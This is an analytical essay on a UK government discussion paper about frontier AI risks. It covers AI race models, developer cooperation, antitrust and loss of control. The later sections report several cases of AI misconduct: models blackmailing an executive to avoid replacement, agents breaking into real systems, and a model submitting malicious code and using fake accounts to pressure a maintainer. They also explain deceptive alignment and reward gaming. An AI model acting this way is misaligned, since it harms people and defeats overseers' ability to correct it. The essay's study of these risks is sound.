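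OpenAI published more figures in November. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents working alone completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for running models. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on agents. These figures show that agents do a good deal of the work, but not how much faster OpenAI's models improve as a result, since the tasks that agents do badly may delay the rest of the work.

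METR tried to measure that directly at Anthropic, over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It studied internal performance data, compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration.

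This estimate warrants caution because it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies, and because most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR's staff also disagree about how to interpret such data. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from an eightfold rise in the code merged each day at Anthropic that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but some of his colleagues rejected this conclusion.

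Acceleration is also difficult to measure from outside the companies. Epoch AI noted, for example, that its own tests can make progress look faster than it is if companies release models more often. The Anthropic and OpenAI evidence is enough to say that AI now speeds up parts of AI research, as DSIT thought it might. Whether the effect will keep growing is much less certain. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, while the writer Naam (2026) argued the sceptical case in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*

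DSIT's practical concern was that faster progress would shorten the time to prepare. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for automated research to address this problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and published this view in November, almost four months later.

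## Competition between developers and weak incentives for safety

Faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, and the companies that could slow it may have little reason to do so. In the UK government's discussion paper, DSIT listed this problem among several conditions that could worsen many specific risks. The passage is two paragraphs long, and its notes list 12 works.

DSIT compared the weak incentives for AI safety to those behind climate change. A company that emits carbon does not pay for all the damage, so it has too little reason to emit less. Economists call the unpaid damage an externality. Society would also bear many of the harms from AI, so companies might not do enough to prevent them. Developers were competing to build products quickly, which could lead to a "race to the bottom" in which they under-invest in safety. A developer that committed to strict standards on its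 own might fall behind. DSIT added that countries face a similar problem with one another, and that continued rapid progress would make the race more dangerous.

The first half of this argument is ordinary economics, and DSIT cited an International Monetary Fund article for it. Its evidence of competition between developers was news reports, including one in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that "we made them dance". These reports are good evidence that companies were in a hurry, but weaker evidence that rivalry made them less careful.

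DSIT drew on existential-risk researchers mainly for the last step of its argument, the claim that a developer cannot easily be careful alone. In note 148, it cited Allan Dafoe's overview of AI governance, a mathematical model from Oxford, OpenAI's charter and a paper by three OpenAI researchers.

### The Oxford race model

At the Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful. DSIT cited the journal version of 2016. The model has these parts:

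- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1 and any disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

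A team gains little by skipping precautions when *μ* is large, because differences in skill mostly decide the race, but skipping them can win the race when *μ* is small.

The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can benefit by departing alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose two teams, with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because the risk of disaster rises by 0.01 in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The team therefore benefits from the cut, and the other team has the same reason to make one. Both have reason to keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss are both 0.005. The chance of disaster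 is then 50%, although both teams would have done better by staying at 0.8.

In general, the equilibrium safety level is *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that fraction is greater than 1. More teams and more enmity both raise the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn about capabilities. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
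|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk is lowest when the teams know nothing, which surprised the authors. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1, because any more caution would let its rival profitably overtake it. Teams that know nothing cannot respond to a close race this way. The third row shows an exception, which the authors also noted. When enmity and *μ* are low, publishing everyone's capabilities can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

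### How far to trust the model

The percentages show how rivalry could lead teams to accept a risk that none of them wants. They are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real companies.

Several of the model's assumptions may make the race look worse than it is. The teams race only once, to a single finishing line, with no customers, courts or regulators, whereas real companies deal with one another repeatedly and can punish a broken promise. The model also assumes that every reduction in safety makes a team faster, but in practice some safety work also makes a product more useful.

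Another optimistic assumption in the model is that any team can be certain of avoiding disaster by choosing total safety. If nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI agent safe, even a careful winner could cause a catastrophe.

The model also contains no externality, because a team that causes a disaster suffers the full loss itself. Teams cut precautions only because they fear losing to a rival. DSIT's carbon example is different, because a polluter with no competitors would still pollute too much. DSIT treated the two problems as one, but they can need different remedies. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would deal with an externality, but it might not stop a race between companies that already have a great deal to lose.

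### Conditions for cooperation

The OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019, cited in note 148) studied how companies might escape the race in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They described the race as a collective action problem in which all the companies would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by taking less care.

Researchers compared what a company can expect from being careful and from being careless, where *p* is the chance that its rival will be careful. Suppose a company gets 3 if both are careful, 0 if only it is careful, 4 if only its rival is, and 1 if neither is. The company then does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. Now suppose a fine reduces the reward for exploiting a careful rival from 4 to 2. Being careful is worth 3*p*, and being careless is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so the company should be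 careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. The fine does not guarantee cooperation, but it makes the company's best choice depend on how much it trusts its rival to be careful.

In this framework, companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, when they gain more from all being careful, and when a careful company loses less to a careless one. It also helps if companies gain little by exploiting a rival and if carelessness by all of them harms everyone. Askell and colleagues recommended correcting false beliefs about rivals, working together on research, opening development to oversight and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

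They wanted companies to be open about their intentions and actions, because openness builds trust. This does not necessarily conflict with the Oxford finding, which concerns capabilities. A company can let others check its safety testing without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough, although in practice the two are hard to separate. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty, warning that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement needs.

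Askell and colleagues were also more doubtful that AI development is a race with a finish line. Companies might compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Being first may also not be worth much, since followers can learn from the leader's research and wait until the market and the rules are clearer. They therefore presented their paper as an analysis of "more pessimistic scenarios".

Dafoe's contribution was broader. In earlier work with Remco Zwetsloot, he argued that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse hides the ways technology creates risk by changing people's incentives. DSIT treats competition as a condition that makes other risks worse, which fits this argument, but the passage has too little detail to show that DSIT took the idea from Dafoe.

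In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, and a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the terms of the Oxford model, this would remove a team from the race and reduce enmity. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and the charter bound no other company.

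DSIT quoted the OpenAI clause in full to support its claim that companies may find it hard to commit themselves unilaterally. The clause only partly supports this claim. OpenAI said it feared a race without time for precautions, but it also made a unilateral promise, though one that required no action until a rival was about to win.

### What DSIT kept and left out

DSIT described the same incentive problem as Armstrong and colleagues but dropped their assumptions about the stakes. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first AI would transform the world and that one careless winner could cause a disaster for everyone. In DSIT's version, no company wins outright, and a careful company suffers only a "competitive disadvantage". A wide range of readers could accept this argument more easily because they didn't need a view on whether one company's AI could dominate the world. But DSIT also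 left out the reason Armstrong and colleagues expected companies to take such extreme risks.

DSIT presented a milder idea of winner-takes-all in the discussion paper's next passage, on market concentration. It wrote that an early lead "might grow over time", and in note 150 it quoted Anthropic's prediction that the companies with the best models of 2025 or 2026 would get too far ahead for others to catch up. DSIT warned that concentration could harm consumers by reducing innovation and choice, and could erode democratic norms.

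DSIT warned about competition between developers and, immediately afterwards, about having too few of them. These warnings point towards opposite policies. In the Oxford model, fewer teams usually means less danger, and the paper suggested encouraging groups to merge. DSIT did not discuss the conflict.

DSIT presented most of the argument as a possibility, writing that companies "may" lack incentives and that unilateral commitments "could" be difficult, but it stated without qualification that competition had been intense.

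### Whether markets reward safety

Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products. Buyers may pay more for them, accidents damage a company's reputation, and injured people can sue. Askell and colleagues accepted that these incentives exist and asked why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

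They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and even its developer may not know. Many victims of a failure would not be customers. Courts can make a company pay only what it and its insurers can afford, which may be far less than the damage from a catastrophe. Lawsuits also come after the harm, which is too late if the damage is irreversible.

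Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy safety practices that attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in it. This is plausible, but he is describing his own strategy, which also helps his company. The strategy works best for practices that recruits and customers can see. Amodei also accepts that commercial pressure towards the bottom is "very real".

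### The 2026 dispute over a slowdown

By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international way of slowing AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026; Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Senior staff signed a statement that month acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). This is better evidence for DSIT's claim than anything in its notes, because it comes from people inside the companies.

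On 12 September, Amodei called on developers to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Companies could take this first concrete step alone, but Amodei wanted them to work with democratic governments to limit the rate of progress.

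Amodei had expected trouble with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported their argument that an agreed slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to an agreement.

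This is almost the reverse of DSIT's reasoning. Competition law leaves companies free to show restraint on their own, which competition discourages, but could block the agreement that might make restraint practical. DSIT's passage on incentives does not mention competition law.

In June, Felstead (2026) explained the legal risk of a joint pause in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn agreements to limit output whatever the justification. A joint pause could look like one of these. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, a safety defence might fail, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar one from engineers who argued that competing on price would endanger the public. An effective pause also needs firm commitments, checks and penalties, which would help a plaintiff prove that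 an agreement exists. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked the antitrust agencies to protect joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

There are good reasons not to leave this to the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objected to an industry policing itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Askell and colleagues had earlier found a precedent for self-policing in nuclear power, where an industry body inspects plants. That scheme has a better reputation than a similar one in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can also penalize nuclear plants.

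Felstead thought legislation would be the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In November Amodei outlined a possible American law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still opposed stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

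## Loss of control in the discussion paper

Competition between developers also plays a part in the most contested section of the UK government's discussion paper, on people losing control of AI. DSIT described two ways this could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems and find them increasingly hard to take back, or AI systems might act to increase their own influence and reduce human control. DSIT said the first would probably make the second easier.

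DSIT acknowledged at the start that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was, but its notes give much more support for the worried experts than for the sceptics. Among the worried, it names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, and it quotes a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and more than 100 professors. For the "many experts" who thought the likelihood very low, it cites one magazine article, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna. DSIT wrote elsewhere in the paper that many researchers, perhaps most, did not regard human-level AI as a concern, but the notes give the impression that the sceptics were few.

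### Handing over decisions

DSIT's argument about gradual loss of control runs as follows:

1. Organisations already use AI systems that cause unexpected harm, often because the systems are cheaper than people or work at least as well.
2. As AI becomes more capable, the economic and competitive incentives to use it will grow.
3. People may rely on it too much. In a Deloitte survey that DSIT cites, 43% of people who used generative AI wrongly believed that its answers were always factually correct.
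4. As the economy comes to depend on AI, restoring human control will cost more. It may also be risky where AI has changed a complex system, such as finance, in ways that people do not understand.
5. AI systems may then steer society against its long-term interests, although no developer intended this.

DSIT stated the second step and the rising cost in the fourth without qualification. It presented the last step only as a possibility, and in note 262 it referred readers to two essays from online forums where people discuss AI risk.

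Paul Christiano, who also sat on the panel that commented on the discussion paper, wrote the first. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) started from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which works. Trial and error helps much less in working out whether a vote for Alice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it favours goals that are easy to measure.

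Christiano expected the measures to diverge from what people care about. An automated company that pursues profit would eventually manipulate its customers and the officials who regulate it. A police force that tries to reduce complaints would suppress them. For a while, people would notice such problems and correct the measures. As the systems became too complex for people to understand, AI would take over correcting them, and it would again pursue something measurable. Many people would be getting richer, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

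In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained why people could not simply reverse course. Once billions of AI workers ran the economy, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to replace them.

The mathematician Andrew Critch wrote the other essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Critch had been a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI. Critch imagined software that does a manager's job. Companies that do not use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, too quickly for banks and regulators to follow. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that they cause harm. Even their own boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people. By the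 time people agree that the companies are a threat, they depend on them too much to shut them down.

Critch told the story three times. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, the banks keep up by automating themselves. All three end the same way because competition pushes every company and country in the same direction, whoever moves first. He concluded that making one company's AI safe would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure. He gave another example of such a process, the race to the bottom on safety modelled by Armstrong and colleagues at Oxford.

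DSIT's discussion paper kept the mechanism described in both essays but left out their endings. In Critch's story, the machines use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people die out. The second half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves and become too powerful to remove. Carl Shulman, who co-developed the Oxford race model, complained in the comments that readers were missing this and thought the essay described only a slow decline. Christiano agreed that he had been unclear about the outcome, and added that the slow period might look quite brief to an onlooker. He also wrote that he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, which the discussion paper doesn't mention either.

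The argument has a gap between the fourth and fifth steps. An automated company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could trade as quickly as one whose AI did not, so competition would not necessarily push human interests aside. Critch's story requires either misalignment, where the companies' AI has drifted away from its owners' aims, or an externality, where the owners are willing to harm everyone else. Shulman also doubted that a slow decline would last. He argued that people who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to repair the rest, and that if they could no longer do so, they would soon lose control altogether.

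DSIT answered the hope that people would notice the danger in time by comparing it to climate change, which many people recognise but nobody has stopped. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the same comparison in more detail. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions continued. He conceded that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause. That would make it easier to act on, so the comparison shows only that a warning may not be enough.

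### Calling today's faulty systems "misaligned"

DSIT supported its first step by claiming that organisations are "already deploying misaligned AI systems". Its examples were recommendation algorithms that increase consumption of extremist content, and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients or recommend the wrong prescriptions. In note 250 it cited *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Deborah Raji and colleagues, but credited the paper to its second author, Elizabeth Kumar.

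Raji and colleagues instead argued that many AI products do not work, and that policymakers and ethicists wrongly assume they do. The next medical source, an article on IBM's Watson, has "Overpromised and Underdelivered" in its title. These authors thought people overestimated AI, and DSIT used their work to introduce a section on AI that might become too powerful to control.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), one of DSIT's sources, distinguished two ways a system can fail in a new situation. It may act incompetently, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal. More capable AI should reduce the first kind of failure but can make the second worse, because the system gets better at achieving something its developers did not want. A medical algorithm that gives a wrong diagnosis looks incompetent. A recommendation algorithm that keeps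 people watching extremist videos is closer to a competent system with the wrong goal, although its owner may have asked it to keep people watching.

DSIT's wording is consistent with its glossary, where alignment covers a system's "goals and behaviours". By that definition, almost any harmful fault is misalignment, and earlier in the paper DSIT called discrimination "a kind of alignment problem". But a page later DSIT uses "misaligned" for future systems that pursue goals of their own, so a reader could easily mistake the Watson article for early evidence of that danger. The article is better evidence for the argument about handing over decisions, because that argument requires only that organisations keep using AI that works badly.

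### Why an AI system might reduce human control

DSIT wrote that an AI system could actively take control only if it had both a disposition to reduce human control and the capabilities to succeed "in the face of countermeasures". A person could give a system this disposition, for example by giving it the goal of preserving itself, a possibility for which DSIT cites Bengio. Terrorists might do this to cause harm, and others might do it because they believe that advanced AI is humanity's natural successor. They might also remove a system's safeguards, and if the safeguards had limited its abilities, they could end up with more capable AI than responsible developers have.

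The disposition could also come from unintended goals. DSIT argued this in four sentences:

- Making sure that AI systems do not pursue unintended goals is an unsolved problem, and an especially hard one for highly advanced systems.
- Researchers have seen many examples of unintended goals in the laboratory.
- "Many possible unintended goals would be advanced by reducing human control."
- Future systems may consistently act to advance their goals, so a system with such a goal might be disposed to reduce human control.

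DSIT endorsed the first three points and hedged the fourth. The third, for which DSIT cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, restates instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals.

Bostrom (2012) had published the thesis two years before the book, in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he argued that some aims would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". For example, an agent whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach has a reason to stay in existence so that it can finish counting. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because with a new goal it would stop counting.

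With one more step, the thesis also explains why an AI system might reduce human control. People can switch a system off, retrain it or compete with it for resources, so a system with the wrong goal would often achieve that goal more easily if they could not. DSIT combined the thesis and this step in one sentence, but did not adopt Bostrom's conclusion about an AI takeover and the resulting human extinction. *The Central Argument Map*, a diagram of the reasoning in *Superintelligence*, places that conclusion in chapter 8, which DSIT did not cite.

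Suppose an agent can reach three outcomes if it stays on and one if people switch it off, and that it ranks the four at random. There is a 75% chance that its favourite outcome requires it to stay on. If it could reach 99 outcomes by staying on and still only one by being switched off, the chance would be 99%. Ngo and colleagues report that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2021, showing that for randomly chosen goals, the best strategies tend to lead to situations that keep more options open. This support for the thesis is limited because developers do not choose goals at random. They train systems to be helpful and to accept correction, and the result depends on how well that training works.

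In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found less support for the thesis. Gallow used decision theory to study what a rational agent with random desires would do. Such an agent would tend to preserve its desires, as Bostrom had predicted, and to favour choices that leave less to chance and keep more options open later. Gallow did not find a general tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results supported Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly. This criticism does not refute DSIT's claim, because DSIT wrote only that "many possible" goals would benefit and left open whether real systems will have those goals.

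Another objection is that AI will understand what people want. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this point against Bostrom, and modern chatbots do usually grasp what a user means. Bostrom's answer was that a system might understand its designers perfectly and still not care what they want. Ngo and colleagues explained how this could happen in systems like today's. A model gets its goals from training rather than by reflecting on them. Training strengthens whatever goals lead to high scores, and a bad goal may score as well as a good one. For example, if human judges reward answers that match their false beliefs, the model may learn to be convincing instead of truthful.

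They added a possibility that DSIT left out of this section. Suppose a model has acquired a long-term goal that its developers would not want and can detect when they are training it. It then has a reason to behave well, because good behaviour makes its release more likely and makes further training less likely to change its goal. Once released, it no longer has that reason. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. If it happened, the usual safety tests could give false reassurance, and people might discover the goal too late to correct it.

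Carlsmith took this seriously but thought it was a fairly specific behaviour. The system would have to care about what happens after training and gain enough from being released, and its developers would have to miss the deception even though they would probably be looking for it. Ngo and colleagues also urged caution in reasoning about events that nobody had yet clearly observed.

### Carlsmith's six premises

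DSIT cites Carlsmith once, for the claim that a system might be disposed to reduce human control. His report makes a much fuller argument, with six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The argument is about systems that make plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. These systems are labelled "powerful AI agents" in the table below.

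| Premise | Probability | Running product | In the discussion paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% | 65% | Hedged: they "might" be developed |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Endorsed: incentives to deploy capable, autonomous AI "will grow" |
| 3. It is much harder to build agents that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | Endorsed in part: alignment is unsolved, but DSIT makes no such comparison |
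| 4. Some agents seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Hedged: a system "might" be disposed to reduce human control |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | Echoed: "many experts" fear a permanent, catastrophic loss of control |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Absent |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, and the version that DSIT cites gives both figures. DSIT gave neither figure and no probability of its own. It also left out the word "existential", which GO-Science used and defined in Annex A. DSIT's argument therefore includes most of the same claims as Carlsmith's but not his conclusion. DSIT credits him with only one of these claims, and others had made similar ones, so the overlap does not prove that it followed his report.

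The percentages are useful mainly for finding where people disagree. Someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's figures except the fifth, and puts that at 10%, gets a total of 1.3%. Someone who instead puts the third and fifth at 80% each gets 21%. If powerful AI agents arrive, the first premise becomes certain, and his original total rises to 7.9% if his other figures stay the same. Carlsmith's own total ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high figures throughout, and he said his estimate varied with his mood. He also had doubts because detailed stories about the future are usually wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

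Bender and Hanna disputed the first premise in *Scientific American*, arguing that chatbots produce plausible text without understanding it, and that talk of human extinction distracts from wrongful arrests, surveillance and other harms that AI already causes. DSIT more mildly doubted whether anyone can assess such futures. Bender and Hanna's claim about understanding is a weaker reply to Carlsmith than it seems, because his argument depends on what a system can plan and do, whatever it understands. Their complaint about priorities does not depend on that claim, and a low probability of catastrophe would not answer it.

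Carlsmith himself raised the strongest doubts about the third premise. He thought that training a system heavily against any visible attempt to gain power might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. Companies would also have good reasons to avoid products that might act against their customers.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel has questioned whether local failures would lead to a global one. If AI improves gradually, he argued, people should see smaller failures first and would presumably stop building systems that kept failing in the same frightening way. Carlsmith partly agreed, noting that countries such as the United States built fewer reactors after nuclear accidents and that societies have largely refused to clone people. But he thought a more capable system might learn to avoid getting caught, so fewer visible failures could mean that the problem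 was either solved or hidden. He also expected less careful developers to continue, which would put pressure on the others. DSIT mentions countermeasures but does not discuss whether early failures would prompt people to take them.

### The laboratory evidence in 2023

DSIT's evidence for unintended goals comes mostly from simple systems. In one experiment, which Ngo and colleagues describe, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze-like game that rewarded it for opening boxes. Each box needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys skilfully, although most were now useless.

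The reward was correct throughout, so the error was in what the agent learned from it. The agent had needed keys to open boxes, but it treated them as worth having in themselves. Ngo and colleagues suggested that something similar could happen with money or other resources, which help with many real tasks.

Another source in note 268 describes a different fault, in which human judges rewarded the wrong behaviour. An AI system was supposed to grasp a ball with a claw, and people judged its attempts on video. It learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

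These experiments are good evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended, but weak evidence about power-seeking, because neither system represented the fact that people controlled it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), published in the same month as the discussion paper, is organised around premises close to Carlsmith's. It similarly found strong evidence of misalignment but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power.

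DSIT then listed "early signs" of capabilities that an AI system could use to gain influence. One was sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with views a user has stated, which one study found was stronger in larger models. DSIT thought that the ability to predict people's views could help a system manipulate them. The study also found that larger models, and those with more training on human feedback, more often expressed a wish to acquire resources and to avoid changes to their goals. DSIT cited the study in three notes but did not mention this result. The omission is odd because the result was closer to DSIT's argument than sycophancy was, although what a model writes about its wishes is a poor guide to what it will do.

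The evidence on persuasion was more direct. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a language model set up to favour one side. In a survey afterwards, those people agreed with that side considerably more often. The study shows that a biased writing assistant can influence people who do not ask for its opinion. However, the researchers chose the opinion and measured its effect straight after the task.

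DSIT concluded from the ARC Evals tests that no system of the time could copy itself and keep running without help. It judged the capabilities as a whole "not sufficient to pose significant risks".

### "Hypothetical and hotly disputed"

DSIT ended the section by calling catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Since then, researchers have produced much stronger evidence about the capabilities and some evidence about the disposition.

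In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for autonomous replication. In 15 of 20 task groups, the best of five models had more than a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. It could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but it struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long. The institute judged that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating on its own.

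Two months later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported how 16 leading models behaved as email assistants in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was also having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive backed down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, which is much closer to DSIT's concern than the agent with the keys. But the researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use.

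Developers can reduce this kind of behaviour, which bears on Carlsmith's third premise. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits, so a good score may be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

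The first serious cases outside a simulation came in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, describes four occasions when Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the models had internet access by mistake. Anthropic found that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

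The UK AI Security Institute described a more troubling case in October 2026, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. It had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against cyberattacks, so ordinary users would not have had the same system. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

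The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model did not attack less often, though when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Ngo and colleagues had made the same distinction in theory, noting that a system may know what people want and act otherwise.

In this case one system combined manipulation and cyber offence, which DSIT had listed separately as early signs, and deceived a real person to get something done. But the model was carrying out a task in a test, and the incident does not show that it had a lasting goal of its own or wanted to escape human control. The incident is evidence that AI agents may pursue a goal by harmful means that people did not intend, but it is much weaker evidence for Carlsmith's fourth premise, which involves a trillion dollars of damage, and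 for his fifth.

There is less to report about the gradual loss of control. AI agents now do a large share of the work at OpenAI, but people still step in on many of the longer tasks. This confirms DSIT's forecast that organisations would hand over more work, but it does not show that they are unable to take it back.

DSIT was right that the risk was hotly disputed, and it still is. "Hypothetical" is now accurate only for the later steps of the argument, in which AI systems gain power on a large scale and people cannot recover it. The improvement since July is hard to interpret because newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays but also said more often that they were being tested. They may have better goals or be better at recognising a test.

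## Existential risk in the Government Office for Science annex

GO-Science used the term "existential risk", which DSIT avoided applying to loss of control. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), or Annex A, discusses "AI and existential risk" in paragraphs 86 to 96. In paragraph 86, GO-Science wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that highly capable future systems could pose an existential threat if they were misaligned or inadequately controlled.

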